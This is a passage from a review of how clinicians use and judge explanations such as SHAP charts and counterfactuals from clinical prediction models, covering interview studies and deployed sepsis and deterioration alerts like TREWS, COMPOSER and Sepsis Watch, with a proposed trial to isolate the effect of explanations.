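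The same list can also mean different things in different patients. The example in Pittsburgh was a child whose predicted risk of death was high mainly because of a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from eye opening, speech and movement. Sedating and paralysing drugs also lower that score. Participants said they would worry less about the prediction if they knew the child had received such drugs, and they regarded the explanation as clinically irrelevant in that case.

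As with the seizure patient, the chart helps staff who have information that the model lacks. But they could discount the prediction too much, because children who need deep sedation are often very ill.

In Zurich, physicians compared the model's output with what they found at the bedside. One pointed out that a patient who can no longer move an arm may be in danger, and that the system "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient". Another wanted to enter examination findings so that the model could combine them with the blood tests. According to Bienefeld and colleagues, the developers wanted to show how the model worked, while the clinicians wanted to check whether its result made sense for the patient.

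Clinicians may not find an explanation useful even when it resembles clinical reasoning. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, discussed an invented example with 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, surgery and oncology. According to Haas and colleagues, these clinicians liked SHAP because it was easy to read, but saw weighted rules as closer to their own reasoning. However, ten of the 15 German participants thought a rule based on two laboratory values was too simple to add much, and one said, "I already knew that." Röber and colleagues also report that attribution scores, such as SHAP's, may be hard to believe because they are so simple.

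### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues also asked how clinicians react to the disagreement problem. They used a real model from Brankovic and colleagues' research that predicts whether a ward patient will trigger the hospital's alarm. Participants saw two patients, each with three main factors from one explanation method and three from another. For the first patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was method 1's top factor, but method 2 left it out. For the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

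The participants were not very concerned about the disagreement. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider it alongside everything else they knew. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. The order of three factors makes little difference to a clinician who would check the patient whatever the explanation. A senior nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation, "I would probably always take that seriously".

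But both predictions were correct, so taking the alert seriously was always the right response. The interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would help staff recognize a false alarm, or what would happen if the choice of treatment depended on which explanation was right. Three participants did warn that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough "to make me less certain". In a hospital, staff would usually see only one of the two lists and wouldn't know that another method disagreed.

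### Before and after clinicians know a tool

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are new to a tool and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it. This is plausible, because a nurse who has never used a tool has few signs that it works besides sensible explanations. After a hundred alerts, the nurse knows how often it has been right. Eleven of the 14 participants said their trust would depend on repeated use, consistent performance and what happened to patients. The Toronto clinicians also said they would keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right for their own patients.

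However, the Australian participants were predicting how they would behave. Eleven had used decision-support tools, none of them AI-driven, and the other three had no experience with computer-based tools. To test the conclusion, researchers would have to follow clinicians for months and record whether they read fewer explanations as they got used to a tool.

Personal experience with a tool can also mislead clinicians. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the response worked. And if staff stop reading explanations because a tool has been reliable for a year, they may not notice when a change in laboratory equipment or record software makes the tool less accurate.

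### Drivers of a score and things staff can act on

Some of the features that most influence a risk score don't help the clinician reading it. Length of stay was the top SHAP feature in one of the deterioration models described earlier, but a senior Australian nurse said this added little because everybody knows longer stays bring more complications. The Toronto clinicians similarly said that age isn't worth highlighting if staff would do the same thing for a patient of any age. In Germany, the top feature was NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, which the internist said doctors can't influence directly.

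Counterfactual explanations show which changes would lower the predicted risk. Six of the 15 German participants saw them as a guide to treatment, and one said they showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Other participants thought it was dangerous to use them this way. Raising the patient's haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The same cardiologist objected to a scenario with a sodium level of 155, which is well above normal. Six participants at first mistook the table's three alternative scenarios for three points in time.

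Bienefeld and colleagues warn that clinicians could mistake a lower score from their tool for a lower actual risk. One physician wanted to know whether giving mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull, would reduce the risk. Entering different blood results would change the score but would not answer that question.

What counts as useful also depends on the reader's job. Barda and colleagues found different preferences among physicians and nurses.

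| | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| **What they wanted to do** | Decide whom to see first, assess a patient's condition and find worrying results | Notice important changes, and either intervene or justify calling a physician |
| **Preferred display** | Interactive, with more detail available | Simple and fixed, with features grouped by type of assessment |

All the nurses attended the same session, so the discussion in that session may explain part of the difference. Both professions preferred percentages to odds and wanted related features combined, such as a single bar for all blood pressure measurements.

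The nurses wanted explanations to help them justify calling a physician, which experiments on reliance don't measure. The Toronto clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This could help a nurse whose well-founded worry would otherwise be ignored, but a persuasive chart is just as useful for defending a wrong prediction. A junior Australian doctor expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than a colleague's intuition.

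The antidepressant co-design study by Jacobs and colleagues provides the clearest example of a display that met the demand for next steps. They worked with 14 primary care prescribers at a US academic medical centre. Ten took part in the first round and eight in the second, including four from the first. The prototype showed an invented patient and the kinds of scores that published models could produce, such as the risk of dropping out of treatment. Its drug recommendations followed rules that the researchers' medical collaborators had written by hand.

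In the first round, the prototype included a chart of the features behind each score, which participants found unnecessary. One said that the features "just feel a little random" and couldn't see how they would change the patient's care. For the second round, the researchers removed the chart and added suggestions for patients at high risk of dropping out, such as an earlier follow-up visit and behavioural therapy. Participants liked these suggestions because they matched what the clinic already did for patients it was worried about. The suggestions came from clinicians who had discussed what they would do with a high score. None came from the model or depended on knowing which features had raised the score.

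Participants were less keen on a "stability score", which estimated the chance that a patient would stay on the same drug. Several couldn't think of a use for it. One worried that patients who seemed stable might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch.

### Explanations when the advice is surprising

The primary care prescribers had little time to think about the model, because the average US primary care appointment lasts about 20 minutes and they needed that time for the patient. They wanted to decide once whether to trust the model, based on evidence such as randomized trials and on whether medical societies and colleagues supported it.

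Participants wanted reasons once the advice surprised them. In the second round, the prototype predicted a high dropout risk for a patient whom one participant described as a "relatively bread and butter, middle-aged, healthy person". Its recommended drugs also included nortriptyline, an older antidepressant that participants would rarely consider early in treatment. They were confused and often abandoned the recommendation. One asked whether the patient was likely to drop out because of side effects or because the drug wouldn't work, which a list of features correlated with dropping out would not have answered.

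Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations on demand that show how and why a recommendation departs from standard care. For nortriptyline, the explanation might be that guidelines recommend other drugs first, but this patient also has severe migraines, which nortriptyline can help. One participant said they would stop and think about this possibility. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, similarly reports that people see explanations as crucial particularly when an AI result differs from a clinician's judgement.

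Explanations on demand save time, but they can't protect clinicians from a model's errors when the clinicians make the same ones. In the CORONET experiment, for example, the advice to send Daniel home would not have surprised a doctor who overlooked his cancer emergency, so that doctor would have had no reason to ask for an explanation. The antibiotic experiment suggested that clinicians may not ask often in any case.

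### Why agreement is weak evidence

Clinicians often praise an explanation because it matches what they already think. Ten of the 15 German participants said the SHAP chart fitted their own view of the case, and one said NT-proBNP was what "I would have guessed at first glance". Twelve of the 14 Australian participants linked trust to agreement with their own understanding of the patient.

Agreement is some evidence that a model works sensibly, but it is little help in judging whether a particular prediction is right. Wrong predictions can have sensible reasons, as in the case of the seizure patient. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 alerts were right and 14 of the 100 had odd bars. Of the 86 with sensible bars, 72 were right, so seeing sensible bars should raise a doctor's estimate of the chance that an alert is right only from 80% to about 84%.

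The cardiologist and the model agree, but their judgments are less independent than they seem because both rely on the same laboratory report. If the sample was contaminated, both will be wrong.

Participants in the German study were likely to agree with the explanations because two experienced cardiologists had checked before the interviews that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible. This precaution was reasonable for a study of chart formats, but it means the participants' agreement shows little about how often the model's explanations would make sense in practice.

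A neonatal doctor in Australia preferred method 2 for one of the patients because it "fits with my ground truth". The published quotation doesn't identify which patient, but if it was the first patient, the doctor preferred the explanation that missed the vital sign that caused the alarm.

Plausible explanations can also persuade clinicians to give up a correct view. One senior Australian doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink a disagreement with the tool, which is dangerous when the tool is wrong, though desirable otherwise. Bergomi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a convincing explanation of incorrect advice can create.

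A model also isn't much help if clinicians trust it only when it confirms what they already know. In Zurich, a resident physician doubted a prediction based partly on a high white blood cell count, knowing of no link between the count and the complication and suspecting a random correlation. Another physician had the same doubt about creatinine but added, "But what if the machine was indeed correct?" Bienefeld and colleagues mention a sepsis alert that was delayed until symptoms appeared because clinicians didn't trust it before then. The delay lost some of the early warning the alert was built to provide.

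### What clinicians asked for and what researchers have tested

The table lists the main requests and the closest test of each in the experiments described so far.

| Request | Studies | Closest test of its effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model works | Jacobs and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues; Barda and colleagues | People moved further towards advice from advisers described as high quality, mostly outside medicine |
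| Uncertainty of the prediction | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues | None |
| Reference ranges or clinical cut-offs | Haas and colleagues; Zihni and colleagues; Barda and colleagues | None |
| Trends | Barda and colleagues; Haas and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues; Tonekaboni and colleagues | None, only ratings |
| Links to guidelines or established evidence | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Bienefeld and colleagues; Jacobs and colleagues | Prescribing rules had no clear effect in the antidepressant experiment |
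| Next steps | Jacobs and colleagues; Barda and colleagues; Tonekaboni and colleagues | A single recommended treatment brought no significant gain in the 2026 sepsis experiment |
| Patient history, treatment and examination findings | Barda and colleagues; Bienefeld and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues | None |
| Short explanations with optional detail | Rahman and colleagues; Haas and colleagues; Jacobs and colleagues | Clinicians rarely opened explanations in the antibiotic experiment |

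Validation evidence is the best-justified of the clinicians' requests, because following a model more often helps if the model really is better than the clinician. But clinicians need more than a single performance figure. When a child who died was compared with one who survived, the Pittsburgh model gave the higher risk to the child who died 94% of the time. However, the researchers had used data up to 24 hours before death for the children who died and up to discharge for those who survived, and telling a dying child from one who is ready to go home is easier than judging two children who are both still in intensive care. An Australian doctor asked for more useful evidence that the tool outperforms clinicians in a hospital like the doctor's own, with similar electronic systems.

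Estimates of uncertainty are popular but have limits too. Some Toronto clinicians suggested that software should report only predictions with very high certainty. This would reduce alarms but would also hide some correct warnings, and it might not catch mistakes like the one about Daniel.

The antidepressant experiment came closest to testing links with clinical knowledge, because its prescribing rules resembled rules that the primary care prescribers had liked, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect. The form of suggested next steps seems to matter, since physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment did better when given one recommended treatment than when given only treatments to avoid.

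Clinicians who ask for explanations before seeing a tool may not find them useful once they try it. The Toronto clinicians, who were discussing imagined tools, repeatedly said that knowing the important features was crucial. At the start of the Zurich project, clinicians rated their intention to use the tool at 6.37 out of 7 and agreed that explanations were important. Those who later tried the prototype found its Shapley values unhelpful, and the primary care prescribers saw no use for their feature chart. The Pittsburgh and German participants were much more positive about the SHAP charts they saw, so reactions seem to depend on the display and its purpose.

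Some requests are also hard to fit on the same screen. Nine of the Australian participants wanted information such as the patient's history and other illnesses, while seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Eight of the German participants suggested combining several types of explanation, and one proposed showing SHAP first and counterfactuals only after a click. That would keep the screen tidy, but perhaps few clinicians would open the counterfactuals.

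Reference ranges would be among the easiest requests to test, because adding them doesn't require a new model. Researchers could show clinicians the same SHAP chart with and without normal ranges, for both correct and incorrect predictions, and count how often they accept the prediction in each case.

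## Sepsis, deterioration and readmission tools in hospital use

Most participants in the studies described so far saw an explanation for the first time during the study. Interviews with hospital staff who use such tools at work suggest that experience with a tool builds more trust than explanations do, but none of the studies compared a working tool with and without its explanation.

### What the tools show

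The most widely used sepsis tool is a module from Epic, a US company that makes electronic record systems. It gives each patient a colour-coded risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* that it can also show each factor's percentage contribution to the score, but only deep in the interface.

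TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows its explanation on the page where doctors respond to the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a list of the patient's measurements with stars beside the most important ones. To choose which measurements to star, the software replaces each value with the population average and checks how much the predicted risk changes. This resembles the Occlusion-1 method described earlier, which resets a feature to a healthy value. The stars don't show the size or direction of the change, so a star could mark a value that lowered the predicted risk.

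*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the COMPOSER sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, which sends emergency nurses a pop-up alert that includes the top reasons for the alert. CONCERN, used at two Mass General Brigham hospitals, predicts general deterioration from nurses' record-keeping, such as how often they record vital signs and what they write in their notes. It shows a green, yellow or red circle, according to *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022). Clicking the circle opens a page with the relative importance of five categories of documentation, the entries behind each category and a trend line.

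Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's hospital uses in its emergency department, shows no reasons for its scores. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues write in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) that they chose not to explain the model to users because experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and because users could not reliably follow how a neural network combines its inputs. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed partly like a drug label, warns staff that the model gives no rationale for high scores.

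Four of these five tools therefore show some form of attribution, though none of the papers describes it as SHAP values. Hospitals could add SHAP values. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (2026) notes that many record systems can run a custom model and show an explanation with each score. It also warns that clinicians may read a SHAP chart as a definitive justification for the prediction.

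### Six clinicians and the Epic module

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and one intensive care nurse at a hospital that had recently adopted the Epic module. The six clinicians had 4 to 17 years of experience, and all had used the module but had come to ignore it.

One reason was that the alerts came too late. Emergency doctors have to consider sepsis as soon as a patient arrives, when the record contains little of the data the module needs. One physician said that staff who relied on it would usually be "three to four hours behind". Sometimes the alert appeared just after a clinician had recorded the diagnosis and started ordering antibiotics, but hospital policy still required someone to respond.

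*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) supports this complaint, reporting that the module's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when it could use only data from before staff ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

The participants also complained of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give a false positive rate of 87%, apparently meaning that 87% of alerts are false, not that the module flags 87% of patients without sepsis. That reading would fit an independent evaluation cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in which only 12% of alerts were correct. An emergency physician already interrupted more than 20 times an hour said that further inaccurate alerts became "noise in the background".

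Four of the six found the score hard to interpret, and participants couldn't see why an obvious case of sepsis might score lower than a less obvious one. Only one of the six knew that the module could show percentages for each factor. That physician still wanted more explanation and said that most staff ignored the score, so poor placement is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that a more prominent position would help much, since the screen is already full of numbers.

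Five participants didn't know what to do next when they saw a high or low score. One clinician said that a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but that a simple prompt to think about sepsis would be useful.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clinicians see the module as a competitor because it gives an answer at the last step of diagnosis instead of helping with the earlier steps. Participants did want help deciding which tests to order. The evidence that they felt threatened is thinner, and both quotations about the module making decisions for doctors come from the same physician. Late alerts and false alarms would be enough to make staff ignore a tool, even if they didn't see it as a competitor.

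### Forecasts and suggested tests in SepsisLab

The researchers responded by building a prototype called SepsisLab. It graphs the patient's past risk and a forecast for the next few hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty. It also lists up to five missing laboratory tests, ranked by how much each should narrow the band. A doctor can click on lactate, for example, and see the expected effect on the forecast before anyone draws blood.

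The software estimates uncertainty by filling in the missing results with many sets of plausible values and running the model on each set. If the predictions vary widely, the uncertainty band is wide. To rank the tests, the software samples 500 possible results for each one and calculates how much the predictions would still vary, on average, once the result was known. The test with the lowest average ranks first.

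A long bar for lactate in SepsisLab means that measuring lactate would make the model more certain. Unlike a SHAP bar, it doesn't show that lactate has raised the patient's predicted risk.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on past intensive care records. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 79% of the time without any laboratory results. This rose to 90% with all the results and 89% with only the 9.6% of results that the software selected.

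A model can become more certain and still be wrong. For the seizure patient described earlier, SepsisLab might well suggest a lactate test, and the high result would then narrow the uncertainty band around a false prediction of sepsis.

The same six clinicians tried the prototype in sessions of about 30 minutes, using records from ten patients, five of whom had sepsis. All six liked the forecasts and the suggested tests. One physician said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Zhang and colleagues treat this response as a sign of good teamwork, but accepting suggestions so readily could also lead to unnecessary tests. Another physician wanted proof that the forecasts matched what happened to patients, and a third warned against showing too much information at once.

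This evaluation shows that the design addressed the complaints of the clinicians who had raised them. The researchers recruited these clinicians through their own contacts, and did not score the clinicians' decisions or compare them with decisions made using the Epic module. It remains unknown whether SepsisLab would improve diagnosis, or whether staff would still use it after a month of false alarms.

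### How staff came to trust TREWS and Sepsis Watch

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits. The clinicians didn't believe understanding its logic for an individual patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore parts of the tool such as the importance measures.

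Clinicians' trust in TREWS came mostly from watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads, validation studies, and the chance to question the developers also helped. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to those the physician treated.

These clinicians may have needed explanations less because they could check the alerts themselves. At this hospital, TREWS sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so a doctor could look for the problem at the bedside. A tool that warns of sepsis before any visible sign gives staff less to check. When the researchers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on such a warning, they suggested trial evidence or the experience of dismissing an alert and later diagnosing sepsis. Such experience is a poor guide,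 because people easily forget the alerts they were right to dismiss.

TREWS also benefited from comparison with the hospital's previous sepsis alert, which staff found repetitive and inaccurate. The study included only current users, so it doesn't show why any clinicians had stopped using TREWS. Several participants worried that colleagues would come to depend on such tools and stop assessing patients themselves.

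With Sepsis Watch, a nurse monitors the model's scores on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about every high-risk patient. The physician then decides whether to treat for sepsis. Before the launch, a few clinicians tried the system for three months without letting it affect care. The team presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, registered a trial in advance, and discussed turning the system off if care didn't improve.

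The nurses began reading each patient's record before they phoned, so that they could answer the physician's questions. Nobody had planned this step. Physicians therefore heard reasons for concern, but these came from a nurse's reading of the record instead of the model's calculation. This could work better than an attribution for the seizure patient, because a nurse might find the seizure in the notes. However, the nurse's reasons may differ from the factors that raised the score, so they can't show whether the model has made a mistake.

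Sendak and colleagues conclude that model outputs don't need explanations but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. They also say that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later, though they give no figures for this change. The paper shows that a hospital can adopt a tool without attributions, but not whether attributions would have helped staff adjust sooner.

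### Clinicians who did want reasons

Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used CONCERN for one to six months. Many wanted to know what had made a particular patient's circle yellow or red. Clinicians who treated the prediction as one piece of information among many needed less detail.

The contrast with TREWS could have several causes. CONCERN's users had less experience with their tool, and the pandemic had limited their training. CONCERN also relies on documentation patterns, which a doctor can't confirm by examining the patient. The contrast fits Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that explanations matter most when a tool is new, but the two tools differ in too many ways for this comparison to test it.

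One physician described a patient whose circle had turned yellow because staff were documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration, but still appreciated the prompt to check. For a tool like this, an attribution showing that documentation frequency drove the score can help a doctor look for such reasons.

Staff who know which entries affect a score can change those entries. Some nurses said they had changed their documentation, or would, to make CONCERN's prediction match their own view of the patient. This may bring help sooner if the nurse is right to worry, but the model may become less accurate if documentation no longer follows the patterns it learned.

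### Whether staff open the details

Record systems can log each time someone opens an explanation page. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used such logs from a randomized trial at four hospitals. Clinicians' use of the detailed prediction screen did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. This is reassuring about fairness, but similar use across groups doesn't show how often staff opened the screen. The logs also can't show whether clinicians opened it for the attribution or the trend line.

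A survey of doctors in training suggests that many don't look beyond the alert. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), 80 respondents knew about their hospital's sepsis alert, but only nine had ever used the "sepsis advisor" linked to it. Another 23 didn't know they could open the advisor from the alert. The survey didn't cover attributions, but clinicians in the antibiotic experiment treated explanations similarly.

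### Readmission scores

Explanations might be more useful for readmission scores than for sepsis alerts, because staff usually have more time to plan a discharge than to treat sepsis. Researchers often add SHAP charts to readmission models, but the evidence from clinicians consists of opinions about the charts. In *The Price of Explainability in Machine Learning Models for 100-Day Readmission Prediction*, a study of heart failure patients, clinicians judged whether the features that SHAP ranked highest could serve as warnings of a bad outcome. Their judgments can't show whether a nurse who sees those features will arrange better follow-up.

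Other papers assume that SHAP explanations help clinicians. *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk* (2026) states that SHAP "enhances clinician confidence" in a model for patients with diabetes. The model's leading features, such as earlier admissions and emergency visits, match clinical intuition.

*Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* (2026) goes further by proposing that doctors choose treatments based on the attributions. For example, it recommends strengthening anti-inflammatory or metabolic treatment if inflammation accounts for most of a patient's predicted risk. This repeats the mistake in the earlier insulin example of treating a feature with a large attribution as a treatment target.

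A fairer test would give discharge teams the same readmission scores with and without the list of factors. Reviewers who didn't know which version a team had seen could judge whether each follow-up plan suited the patient.

### Why better outcomes are not evidence for explanations

COMPOSER's results show how easily people could credit an explanation with a benefit without evidence. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments before and after the launch. Afterwards, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. Only 0.8 points of that 1.9-point difference were an observed fall, from 10.3% before the launch. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's estimate that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

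Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the list of top reasons may have contributed nothing, because the programme also included the risk score, the alert, training for nurses and a quick way to message doctors. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may also have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, and they say they could not draw definitive conclusions about cause or mechanism from their study.

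They suggest nurses' responses as a possible mechanism. The table shows how much sooner patients whose alerts were answered received antibiotics than patients whose alerts went unanswered, after adjusting for age, illness and other factors.

| Nurse's response to the alert | Antibiotics sooner by |
|---|---|
| Will notify the doctor immediately | 20 hours |
| Sepsis treatment or tests already in progress | 19 hours |
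| No infection suspected | 13 hours (p = 0.052) |

The differences in both rows probably reflect, at least in part, which patients already looked ill. In the first row, treatment was faster when the doctor was alerted. But the second row is almost the same, and there the alert can have added little because treatment was already under way.

Studies of TREWS have a similar weakness. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't address it. The faster response may not explain the difference, because clinicians may respond faster to patients with clearer symptoms, or on quieter shifts when all care is better.

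Randomized trials solve that problem but still test the whole tool. In the CONCERN trial, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the tool than under usual care. The trial covered 74 clinical units and 60,893 hospital encounters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Neither trial can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the alert.

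### A rollout that could isolate the explanation

A hospital could measure the effect of SHAP-style explanations separately from that of the rest of the tool by introducing the explanations last. It would first run the model silently to check its accuracy, then launch the score, alert, training and workflow everywhere without explanations. Once staff were used to the tool, the hospital would randomly choose some wards to receive explanations. Randomizing wards is better than randomizing individual alerts because a nurse who sees explanations for some patients may apply what she learns to others.

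A hospital could test whether TREWS's attributions, which are shown as stars, help staff by hiding the stars on some wards and leaving the list of measurements in place. If staff made better decisions with the stars, the hospital would know that the attributions had helped, and not just seeing the measurements together.

The hospital wouldn't have to invent wrong advice, because real tools often give false alerts. About 20% of high-risk alerts are correct at the thresholds chosen for Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER, and clinicians confirmed sepsis after 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Reviewers who didn't know which display staff had seen could use the later record to decide whether each patient had sepsis. The hospital could then compare the displays by how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics and how often patients without it received unnecessary antibiotics. These comparisons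 would fill all four cells of the table described at the start with data from real patients.

Such a trial is feasible if it measures how often staff act on alerts. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or roughly 570 correct and 2,250 false alerts a year. If a year of alerts were split evenly between the two displays, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points for correct alerts and 6 points for false ones. It would need somewhat more alerts to detect these differences because staff on the same ward tend to respond alike.

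Mortality would be a much less practical measure, because detecting a fall from 9.5% to 8.5% would take about 26,000 patients with sepsis. COMPOSER's two emergency departments would need nearly nine years to see that many, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model by then.
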